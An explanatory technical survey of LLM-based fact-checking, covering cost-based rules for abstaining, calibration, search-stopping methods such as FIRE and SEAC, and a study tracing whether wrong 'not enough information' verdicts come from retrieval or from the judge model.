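Extra roles didn't help much either. Using the 9B Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one, and the 9B judge's otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts, while the vote of five gave 196 for about the same computation. Using an auditor from a different developer also didn't make the errors more independent. Qwen 27B and Gemma, as single judges, were wrong on 124 of the same claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

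No version of the Tribunal judged any of the conflicting claims correctly. It can return "conflicting" only if the auditor accepts quotations on both sides, which happened in two of the six versions' 958 verdicts. The single judges did little better, though their instructions may partly explain this. The prompt reserves "conflicting" for passages that contradict each other on the same point, with nothing to resolve the disagreement, while AVeriTeC's label also includes cherry-picked claims. Given the claim about American emissions, a judge that followed the prompt could reasonably answer "supported", and the benchmark would count that as an error. Because AVeriTeC puts both kinds of claim under one label, these scores don't show whether a judge overlooked a real conflict or followed the prompt.

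## Whether to answer, search again or abstain

After estimating whether its evidence is enough, a fact-checker can give a decisive verdict, search for more evidence, or abstain by answering "not enough information" (NEI). The best choice depends on that estimate and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### A decision rule with costs

Suppose that a right verdict costs nothing, a wrong one costs $W$ and an abstention costs $A$. If the system's best verdict has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $(1-p)W$ on average. The system should therefore answer only if

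$$
(1-p)\,W < A, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{A}{W}.
$$

If the penalty is 10 for a wrong verdict and 2 for abstaining, the threshold for answering is a 0.8 probability that the verdict is correct. At a probability of 0.9, the average penalty for answering is 1, which is lower than the penalty for abstaining, but at 0.7 it is 3. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to work by Chow in 1970. The two decisive verdicts can have different thresholds. If the penalty for wrongly refuting a true claim is 20, the threshold for "refuted" rises to 0.9.

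Many benchmarks score an abstention on a true or false claim as an error. That makes $A$ equal to $W$, so the threshold is zero and a system should always guess.

Searching again is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the search itself adds. Suppose the system has the two Acme passages about Mira and puts the chance that she was born in France at 0.7. It should abstain, for a loss of 2. Now suppose another search has a 50% chance of finding which country Alder is in. With that information, the verdict would be right 98% of the time and the average loss would be 0.2. If the search finds nothing, the system abstains as before. The expected loss after searching is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1, a reduction of 0.9, so the search is worth making if it adds less than that. With only a 10% chance of finding the country, the reduction is 0.18, so a system can be very unsure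 and still have no reason to search.

When evidence arrives piece by piece, a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s determines when to stop searching. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making AI agents' decisions easier to audit, applies this test. Each piece of evidence raises or lowers the log-odds of the claim, and the search stops when the total goes above $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ or below $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim and $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of rejecting a true one. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the odds have to reach 95 to 1 before the claim is judged supported. If each supporting page is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, that takes four pages.

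The test assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If all four pages copied the same news report, they provide about as much evidence as one page, and the system has stopped far too early. Wald's test also doesn't include abstaining as an outcome, so a real system needs a limit on searches and must abstain when it reaches that limit. TRACE recommends that the system then report what is missing and which further evidence would reduce the uncertainty most.

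### Coverage, accuracy and calibration

Coverage is the share of claims on which a system gives a decisive verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should raise selective accuracy. Neither figure means much alone, since a system can reach 100% selective accuracy by giving a verdict on only one easy claim.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a system on 95 claims, all labelled true or false, and allowed it to answer "uncertain". The system gave a true-or-false verdict on 93.7% of the claims (its coverage), and 97.8% of those verdicts were correct (its selective accuracy). The table below gives the corresponding counts, and its last column applies the costs of 10 and 2.

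| System (all use GPT-5.4) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, must answer | 92 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Web search, must answer | 93 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Web search and other tools, may abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 | 32 |

The six abstentions prevented no errors compared with the search system that had to answer. That system made only two errors in total, so it answered at least four of the six claims correctly. Yang considers the abstentions sensible given weak evidence, because five of the six rested on ordinary web pages, but so did most of the claims that the abstaining system answered. Abstention had little room to help in this test, which has only 95 claims, most of them easy for GPT-5.4 even without a search.

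The decision rule also requires a calibrated estimate, meaning that verdicts given a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Suppose a model reports 0.9 on 100 claims but is right on only 70. The rule tells it to answer them all, at a cost of 300, when abstaining would have cost 200. A common measure sorts verdicts into groups $B_b$ by reported confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

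$$
\text{expected calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_b) - \text{confidence}(B_b)\bigr|.
$$

On this measure, the system that could abstain scored 0.051, worse than the 0.010 scored by the search system that could not abstain. Part of the gap arises because Yang scores every "uncertain" as a wrong verdict given with the confidence the model reported.

Calibration isn't enough either. A model that reports 0.9 for every claim and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help to choose which claims to leave out. One tool in *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for invented references, had this weakness. It wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine references whether or not the researchers set aside the cases on which it was least confident.

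A model's confidence must also adjust as the evidence changes during a search. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) calibrates models separately for each state of the evidence, using the share of right answers among ten samples as the target. This target is rough, with a standard error of about 0.13 if the true rate is 0.8, but such errors should partly cancel out over many training examples.

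### Retrieved text reduces abstention

In 2024, Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text, but that many of their additional answers were wrong. Abstentions fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some decline is expected, because retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions correctly. But when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on multi-hop questions.

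Those models are old, but an October 2026 test by Ai and colleagues found the same pattern when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged scientific claims. The model judged 718 claims from memory, then again with five retrieved abstracts for each. The published rates imply that abstentions fell from about 50% to 19%. Correct verdicts rose from 37% to 47%, but wrong ones rose from 14% to 34%. On claims about unstable states of atomic nuclei, the model abstained 95% of the time without the abstracts and made almost no errors. With them, it was wrong on more than half.

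With penalties of 10 and 2, the abstracts made the model's verdicts worse. The instructions probably contributed, because they allowed the model to answer "refuted" when a thorough search had found no support, and five abstracts are not a thorough search. Ai and colleagues had removed many claims that a small model could answer from memory, so the rates aren't typical of scientific claims.

### Combining a sufficiency rating with confidence

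The simplest policy is to abstain whenever a sufficiency rater finds the evidence insufficient. In question answering, this discards many correct answers, because the models Joren and colleagues studied were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. Memorised knowledge probably explains most of these. In other cases the model could guess, such as when asked which of two bands has more members, or the rater had made a mistake.

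An invented example shows what is lost. Out of 50 questions with insufficient context, a model would answer 20 correctly and 30 wrongly. At the costs above, answering them all costs 300 and abstaining on them all costs 100. A perfect guide to which answers were right would reduce the cost to 60. Joren and colleagues tried to approach that by combining the rating with the model's confidence:

1. The small rater FLAMe reads the context in chunks of up to 1,600 tokens, and the context counts as sufficient if any one chunk is.
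2. The answering model estimates its own chance of being right. For open models, this meant sampling 20 answers and asking the model five times whether each was correct. GPT and Gemini, which are expensive to query so often, stated a probability along with the answer.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the two signals into a predicted chance of error.
4. The system abstains if that chance is above a chosen limit.

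Adding the sufficiency rating to confidence raised the share of right answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest settings. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the fitted model gave the sufficiency rating no weight. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy on MuSiQue (18.4%), which made confidence a good enough guide. The use of chunks may also have contributed, because MuSiQue's questions combine two to four facts and a rater that reads the chunks separately can miss evidence spread over several of them.

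They also tried training models to abstain by replacing some answers in the training data with "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers, but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

The calibration requirement and the method of combining signals apply to verdicts as well as answers. The argument against abstaining on every insufficient case applies less well. A claim has only two decisive verdicts, so guesses are right more often than in open questions, and readers can't check a verdict based on insufficient evidence even when it is correct. High confidence is better used to flag a possible mistake by the rater, so that the system searches again or sends the claim to a person.

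### FIRE and other rules for stopping a search

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, built a fact-checker that decides after each search whether to continue:

1. A language model reads the claim and any evidence collected so far, which at the start is none. It gives a verdict of true or false if it is confident, and otherwise writes a search query.
2. The system runs the query on Google and adds the text snippets from the results to the evidence.
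3. The model reads everything again and makes the same choice. If it starts repeating nearly identical queries, or the results are nearly identical, the loop ends early.
4. When the system reaches its limit on searches, the model must choose true or false.

FIRE therefore stops when the model is confident, whether or not the evidence is sufficient. It can give a verdict without searching, and can never abstain. The table compares it with SAFE, an earlier system that makes a fixed number of searches for every claim. The scores are F1 on false claims, and the cost covers all 559 claims.

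| System, with GPT-4o | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | $9.27 |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | $3.95 |
| FIRE, searching disabled | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | $1.70 |

FIRE did about as well as SAFE for less than half the cost. Xie and colleagues report larger savings, with a 7.6-fold cut in language model costs and a 16.5-fold cut in search costs, but those figures come from comparing FIRE, running on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, with the average of several other systems.

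On two of the three datasets, FIRE scored slightly higher on false claims when it couldn't search. It saved money largely because GPT-4o could answer from what it had learned in training, which a checker of new claims can't count on. The tests also reveal little about abstention, because Xie and colleagues left out claims that the source datasets labelled "not supported". They examined 135 of FIRE's errors and attributed 16 to false memories and 30 to insufficient or inaccurate evidence, including cases with no retrieved evidence. Abstaining might have prevented some of these errors. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* later tested a similar loop and found that it helped on one dataset but not on another.

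Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop or Clarify?*, come closer to the cost rule. Their system, SEAC, starts with a verdict and an estimate $u$ of the risk in accepting it, based on signs such as low confidence, poor coverage of the claim and conflict between passages. It then looks up similar situations from earlier claims and estimates from them how much another search would help, $g$. It searches again if

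$$
u + g - C > T,
$$

where $C$ is the cost of a search and $T$ a fixed threshold. Two equally uncertain claims can therefore get different treatment if searching has helped with one kind and not the other.

Unlike the cost rule, the formula adds the risk to the expected gain, so a very risky verdict can trigger a search even when such searches have never helped. SEAC also measures the gain without using the correct labels. It relies on a fall in estimated risk and better-looking evidence, so a search that makes the system more confident in a wrong verdict counts as a success. Even so, SEAC had higher average accuracy than the methods it was compared with on SciFact, FEVER and LIAR (a set of political statements), though the SciFact result was inconclusive. The system could make at most two extra searches on SciFact and one on the other datasets.

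For multi-hop claims, a stopping rule should check every fact the claim depends on. *HALT* (2026) does this for questions by listing the facts a question needs and stopping only when the retrieved text covers them all. For the Acme claim, these would be the founder, the founder's birthplace and the country it is in. A looser version, which stopped when the text covered any one fact, ended the search in the first round for 77% of HotpotQA questions. To test the strict rule, the researchers gave it the list of facts from a different question. It still counted every fact as covered for 20% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 68% when it had the right list, so its matching is fairly loose.

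Agents left to decide for themselves when to stop searching often choose the wrong time. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study, SeekBench, in which search agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of cases. Agents can also search for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), they kept searching even after rating their results as useless. One model, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier when it was allowed to give up, but it did so regardless of what it had found. When it was given an explicit stopping rule, its decisions only partly followed the evidence. A developer who wants a search to stop based on a sufficiency rating should enforce that rule in code.

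### A trained sufficiency rater

The fact-checker of Ai and colleagues collects facts from scientific papers in rounds. After each round, a sufficiency rater scores the collection from 0 to 1, and the search ends when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. The rater is a very small neural network that takes ten numbers as input instead of text, including how closely the papers match the claim, how much they disagree, how recent and well cited they are, and how many there are.

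Ai and colleagues trained it on the 279 claims in SciFact-Open. For the 206 claims with at least one paper for or against, the label depends on how evenly the papers split. With $N_s$ supporting and $N_r$ refuting papers, the evidence counts as insufficient if

$$
\frac{\min(N_s, N_r)}{N_s + N_r} \ge 0.5,
$$

which happens only when the two sides are exactly equal. For the other 73 claims, they added one to three irrelevant papers and labelled the result insufficient.

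Searching again after an even split is reasonable, but the cut-off is crude because five papers against four counts as sufficient, and so does a single paper. A separate rule partly corrects for this by continuing the search until there are at least three papers, except in the last round. The training data also contain no evidence sets with one necessary fact removed, so the rater was trained to recognise agreement and relevance but was not directly trained to recognise gaps like the one in the Acme case.

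To compare stopping rules, Ai and colleagues ran the same fact-checker on 200 claims and changed only the rater. The counts below are calculated from their published rates. The cost column again uses 10 and 2 and excludes searching.

| What controls the search | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rater | 154 | 25 | 21 | 292 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as rater | 151 | 28 | 21 | 322 |
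| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted as rater | 145 | 26 | 29 | 318 |
| Random scores | 139 | 27 | 34 | 338 |
| Instruction to use all four rounds | 130 | 33 | 37 | 404 |

The trained rater's lead over Sonnet could easily be due to chance. The rater did significantly better than Haiku on three of the five groups of claims, but those are the three groups on which it beat every other rule. It also did significantly better than the instruction to use all four rounds. Random scores also beat that instruction, so only part of the difference is due to the rater.

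The number of wrong verdicts hardly varied, from 25 to 28 among the three raters and 27 with random scores. A better stopping rule mainly turned abstentions into right verdicts. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the rater can detect when the system is about to give a wrong verdict. Every claim in the test has a settled answer, so the experiment can't show whether the rater would let the system abstain when the literature doesn't settle a claim.

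Even so, matching Sonnet with a network this small is a good result, especially as the network wasn't trained on any claims from the main test. Some of those claims were about planets and nuclear physics, far from the network's biomedical training papers. In a separate comparison on 101 claims about proteins, Haiku gave nearly every evidence set a score close to 1, while the network gave mostly low scores and kept the search going longer.

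### Telling a model to abstain

The simplest approach is to tell the judge to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Setiawan (2026) tested this on three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. When the retrieved passages lacked the answer, models given this instruction answered at most 1% of the questions. Setiawan then took a passage that contained the correct answer, replaced that answer with a wrong one (for example, Anne Archer instead of the singer Tami Lynn), and put the altered passage among four that didn't contain the answer.

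| Instructions or check | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Also abstain if the model's memory gives a different answer | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Also abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

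With the plain instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The altered passage is sufficient evidence for a false answer, so a prompt about sufficiency can't be expected to catch the error.

Comparing the answer with the model's memory caught many more of the planted errors but also discarded about half of the correct answers that the models had drawn from good passages. Small models remember too little for this check to work well. Without passages, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions with planted errors. A larger model might do better, but it would have nothing in memory to compare with an answer about a new claim. For fact-checking, it seems more promising to check the source or look for a second independent one.

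Stronger models also have trouble abstaining. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions that left out necessary information. In some cases a model's reasoning identified that information was missing, but the model gave a definite answer anyway. This is another reason to record the sufficiency judgement separately and let a program act on it. Some smaller models err in the other direction. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to abstain even when they had enough information, while Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly on every question with contradictory evidence.

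How often a model abstains also depends on the wording of the prompt. In HALLMARK, rewording the instructions changed the share of references that Claude Sonnet marked "uncertain" from 2.0% to 8.7%. Earlier turns in a conversation can have a much larger effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) first showed models a turn that proposed an answer to a question, then gave them evidence that didn't settle the question. When the answer appeared as the model's own confident reply, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points. When a user insisted on the answer and asked for confirmation, gpt-oss's rate rose by 41.3 points.

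That rise may come from the request for confirmation rather than the user's pressure, since a model that can't confirm something may respond that it can't. If so, a prompt that asks whether the evidence confirms a claim could produce more abstentions than one that asks for the most likely verdict. Developers therefore need to settle the prompt's wording before they choose a threshold, and recheck the calibration whenever they change the prompt or the model.

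## Separating failures of search from failures of judgement

When a fact-checker answers "not enough information" (NEI) on a claim whose reference label is supported or refuted, there are four possible causes, and a developer can't tell from the answer alone which part of the system to repair.

| Cause | In the Acme case | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The search didn't find the evidence | No query returned the sentence about Alder | The search or the document collection |
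| The system found the evidence but dropped it | The sentence about Alder was among the search results but not in the evidence set | The selection step |
| The judge declined to conclude | The judge read all three passages and answered NEI | The judge or its instructions |
| A rule overturned the judge | The judge answered supported, and a program changed the verdict to NEI | The rule |

In the first two cases, NEI is the correct verdict on the evidence the judge had. Only the last two are wrong abstentions.

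*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the November 2026 study that the Acme example comes from, measures these causes separately. For every claim, Pavlíček and colleagues saved the search results, the evidence set, the judge's reply and the final verdict, then traced how far the reference evidence got through these stages.

The study used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a follow-up with claims people wrote to fool fact-checking systems) and 100 from AVeriTeC. In the main experiment, one model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, did all the searching and judging. It checked each claim against two collections.

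The small collections hold only reference evidence. All the FEVER claims share 46 passages and the FEVER 2.0 claims share 52, while each AVeriTeC claim has its own collection of one to ten questions with the annotators' answers. A search returns up to 40 passages, so it should almost always find the relevant ones, and almost any remaining error must come from a later step. The full collections are all of Wikipedia as distributed with FEVER (20.8 million passages) and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages.

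The researchers had already used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the scores may be higher than they would be on new claims. The comparisons between components may also be affected.

### Extra searching when the evidence is easy to find

The study compares five ways of controlling the search:

- **Single pass:** the system searches once, using the claim as the query.
- **Gate:** the model reads the evidence set and decides whether it is enough. If not, it writes a query for the missing fact, such as which country Alder is in.
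- **Question ledger:** the model writes up to three questions before searching, then searches again for any that remain unanswered.
- **Dependency controller:** the model plans up to four steps and puts each answer into the next query. It must find a source that names Mira as the founder before it looks for her birthplace.
- **Tool agent:** the model chooses its own actions, with a limit of six searches.

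The table gives accuracy on the small collections, with all methods except the agent using the same combination of word matching and meaning-based search.

| Search control | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Question ledger | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |
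| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 4.3–7.2 |

The single pass already gave the judge complete reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that have reference evidence, so the other methods had almost nothing left to find. Between them, the gate and the ledger changed whether 22 verdicts were right. In 21 of those cases the judge received exactly the same input as in the single pass, so the change was due to random variation rather than searching.

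The dependency controller did much worse, partly because it needs a valid structured reply at every step. If any step failed, the study counted the whole claim as an error, even though the judge still returned a verdict. A larger model might follow the format more reliably.

### NEI verdicts despite complete evidence

With the single pass, 34 claims with a decisive label ended as NEI, and the judge had complete reference evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it gave a different verdict, and a program changed that verdict to NEI under one of these validation rules:

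- **Stance alignment:** for a decisive verdict, the judge must have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage:** for a verdict of supported, the judge must report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** if the judge marks passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
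- **Attribution review:** if the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search found the annotated sentence, according to which the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the stance rule changed the verdict to NEI.

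The rule prevented a worse error here, since the system would otherwise have presented a false claim to readers as supported. But it also discarded useful information. The same contradiction occurred on five of the 33 claims, and in all five a program that derived the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have produced the right label.

The next table breaks down all 33 cases. The split between judge and rules comes directly from the saved replies, but Claude, an AI model, proposed the finer categories after reading the cases, and nobody checked them independently.

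| Why the claim ended as NEI | Claims |
|---|---|
| **A rule changed the verdict** | **18** |
| The verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 |
| The verdict was right, but the judge had marked no passage to match it | 3 |
| The attribution review withheld the verdict | 8 |
| The judge answered "conflicting" without adequate passages on both sides | 2 |
| **The judge abstained** | **15** |
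| It wouldn't infer the verdict from a stated property | 5 |
| It didn't resolve an unusual paraphrase | 2 |
| It didn't accept evidence about the claim's origin as a refutation | 4 |
| It didn't take a step of arithmetic or evaluation | 4 |

### What the validation rules cost

Of the 18 verdicts that the rules changed, ten had been right and eight wrong. Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts, including five where the judge had missed that the right answer was NEI. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than a program that always answered "refuted" would get. Correct verdicts rose from 80 to 81 on FEVER and stayed at 69 on FEVER 2.0.

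The attribution review caused most of the harm. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct, and two of those seven were on claims that weren't attributions. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date. The other was "35% of revenue goes to states", where the program misread "states" as a verb.

Such a rule can also be judged by the penalties used earlier, 10 for a wrong verdict and 2 for an abstention. Publishing those ten verdicts would have incurred a total penalty of 30, while withholding them incurred 20, so even this rule was worthwhile by that measure. But the judge was right on 71% of AVeriTeC claims before the rules applied, so withholding ten of its verdicts at random would have done about as well. A useful rule has to pick out verdicts more likely than average to be wrong, and there is no sign that this one did.

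*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* gives another example of an overly strict rule. Three of the single judges refuted the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained because one of its rules requires a claim to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this one doesn't.

### When the judge wants an explicit statement

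One of the 15 claims on which the judge itself abstained is that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The evidence describes it as a science-fiction film. FEVER's annotators labelled the claim refuted, but the judge answered NEI because a science-fiction film can also be a horror film.

The judge's verdict is reasonable, because the film claim has the same structure as "Shakira is Canadian", which is NEI under FEVER's guidelines. The annotators accepted an inference from how people usually describe films, that a writer who calls a film science fiction would probably have mentioned horror if it were mainly a horror film. Whether this is enough depends on the standard of proof, and a developer who wants such inferences accepted should say so in the judge's instructions.

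In other cases, the judge was wrong to answer NEI because the evidence was sufficient. In two of them, it had a person's date of birth but didn't recognise "started living" as a way of referring to birth. In another, it had two counts but didn't divide one by the other to check a percentage. Both steps require only ordinary language understanding and inference.

The four cases about origins involve claims that came from satirical or fabricated news. The judge objected that the passages showed where the story came from but not whether the event had happened. Glockner and colleagues described this problem. Whether the passages are sufficient again depends on whether a fact-checker may refute a claim because its source is worthless.

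"Complete reference evidence" therefore means only that the judge received what the annotators considered sufficient. Some of the 33 abstentions are clear errors, and others are disagreements about the labels.

### The same evidence with ten judges

To find out whether other models abstain in the same way, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges the same evidence set for each of the 293 claims, 215 of which have a decisive label.

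| Judge | Decisive claims that ended as NEI (of 215) | Changed to NEI by a rule | Net effect of the rules on correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17 | 10 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 40 | 8 | −5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43 | 4 | −2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 60 | 5 | +3 |
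| Muse Glimmer 30B | 75 | 21 | −15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 82 | 3 | 0 |

The share of decisive claims that ended as NEI ranges from 8% to 38%. For every judge except the 9B model, most of these verdicts were the judge's own. The contradiction in the Labor Day case also appeared in eight of the ten judges, so it isn't limited to one small model.

The effect of the rules depends on how a model fills in its reply. With the rules applied, Muse Glimmer lost 15 correct verdicts overall, largely because it often answered "supported" while marking the evidence as covering only part of the claim. A developer who changes the judge should therefore test the rules again.

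The judges also tended to abstain on the same claims. At least seven of the ten abstained on 26 claims, 15 of them from AVeriTeC, while none abstained on 76. Those 26 claims may be difficult, their labels may rest on generous inferences, or the models may share a weakness.

The comparison doesn't show which, because nobody checked whether these evidence sets contained the complete reference evidence. Most probably did, since they came from the small collections, where the search rarely missed anything. The experiment also used an earlier prompt and left out the attribution review, so its figures can't be compared with the main system's. The 9B model's low count doesn't show that it is the best judge, because the system's developers wrote the prompt while working with that model, and a judge can guess instead of abstaining.

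*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* later included the annotated evidence in every set, so a failure to retrieve it could not explain an abstention. Its 27-billion-parameter judge still answered "not enough information" (NEI) on 59 of 105 supported claims. Judges therefore do abstain wrongly or too strictly when the evidence is present, at least with these compressed models and this prompt.

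### The same claims with the full collections

Accuracy fell sharply when the system had to search the full collections. The single pass lost 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Pavlíček and colleagues left out the dependency controller in this test but ran the single pass twice.

| Search control | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
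| Single pass, second run | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% | not reported |
| Gate | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

The second run shows that the smaller differences mean little. The judge received identical input for 292 of the 293 claims, and its settings should have made its replies repeatable, yet it returned a different verdict on 32. The researchers suspect that the server's reuse of earlier computations caused this, but they didn't confirm it. With about 100 claims per dataset, a method would also need a net gain of roughly eight to twelve claims for the result to be clearly more than chance.

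This time extra searching could help, because the single pass had failed to retrieve complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims even though the collection contained it. The gate completed the evidence for only one of them. The ledger completed it for five claims but lost complete evidence for two others.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a server setup that made replies more consistent, the gate corrected seven verdicts and turned one correct verdict wrong. This gain was small, took more than twice as many model calls, and could still be due to chance. The ledger and the agent showed no clear gain.

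The agent's best result was on AVeriTeC, where it led the single pass by six points in the first run and seven in the repeat. Either lead could be due to chance. Better searching probably doesn't explain them, because the agent's evidence sets contained the complete reference evidence less often than the single pass's did. Much of the agent's lead came from claims labelled NEI or conflicting.

A further test used 714 Wikipedia claims that the researchers had never worked with. The agent got 54.2% right and the single pass got 55.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the agent being 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better, which rules out all but a very small benefit from the agent for this model and this kind of claim. The researchers did no such follow-up for AVeriTeC.

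### What went wrong in the full collections

The following table sorts the single pass's errors on claims with reference evidence by the first point at which that evidence was missing.

| Where the reference evidence was lost | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search didn't return it | 0 | 28 |
| The selection step dropped it | 2 | 3 |
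| It reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

For AVeriTeC, the two columns measure different things, so the apparent shift from failures of judgement to failures of search may not be real. In the small collections, complete evidence means all the annotators' answers. In the full ones, it means at least one passage from every web page the annotators cited, and that passage may not be the relevant one. A missing page also doesn't prove that a failed search caused a wrong verdict, since another page may contain the same fact.

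Missing pages can't fully explain the drop on AVeriTeC. All 37 errors in the first row are AVeriTeC claims, but the system did no better when every cited page was in the collection. Correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 on the 39 claims with every cited page present, and from 38 to 23 on the 60 claims with at least one missing.

Part of the difference probably comes from the form of the evidence. The small collections contain short answers that annotators wrote while working from a finished fact-check, and some of these answers state the fact-check's conclusion. The full collections contain ordinary page text, and the search has to pick a few useful passages out of hundreds of thousands.

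On the Wikipedia datasets, the system was about as accurate on claims with reference evidence as it had been with the small collection. It got 56 of 66 right on FEVER, down from 57, and 45 of 62 on FEVER 2.0, up from 44. Nearly all the loss in accuracy was on claims labelled NEI, where correct verdicts fell from 24 to 6 of 34 on FEVER and from 25 to 8 of 31 on FEVER 2.0. In 48 of the 51 errors on these claims, the system gave a decisive verdict.

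### Wrong verdicts or overlooked evidence

A decisive verdict on a claim labelled NEI may be correct, because FEVER's annotators missed some evidence that a system searching all of Wikipedia could find. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the evidence justified the decisive verdicts, so they report only that agreement with the labels fell.

However, wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the fall. On the 714 new claims, the single pass answered NEI for only 13 of the 72 FEVER claims labelled NEI. If the judge were right about the other 59, about four in five of the labels would be wrong. That is far above the rate of about 46% in Kolli and colleagues' sample, which contained only claims for which their system had found evidence.

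The small collections also made the judge look better at recognising NEI than it was. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled NEI, 39 had no passages on their subject in the small collection, and the system got 38 of these right. The other 26 had related passages, and it got only 11 of those right. The full collection has related passages for nearly any subject, so the easy cases mostly disappear. Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness with related passages in judges trained on unrelated evidence, but this judge had no such training.

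*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* gives an example of a decisive verdict based on a passage that doesn't settle the claim. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the evidence set contained only passages written for other claims. One of them traced an unrelated story to a prank website called React 365. The 9B version of the Tribunal quoted this passage as proof that the claim came from a prank site and returned a verdict of "refuted". The quotation was genuine, so a program that checks quotations would find no error.

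The judge's memory may also affect its accuracy. With word matching alone, the single pass recovered complete evidence for 11 fewer FEVER claims than with the combined search, but its overall accuracy was no lower, at 66%. The judge may have used other Wikipedia sentences that also settle the claims, or it may have answered from memory. Testing the judge without the passages it cites could help to separate these explanations.

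### When searching does help

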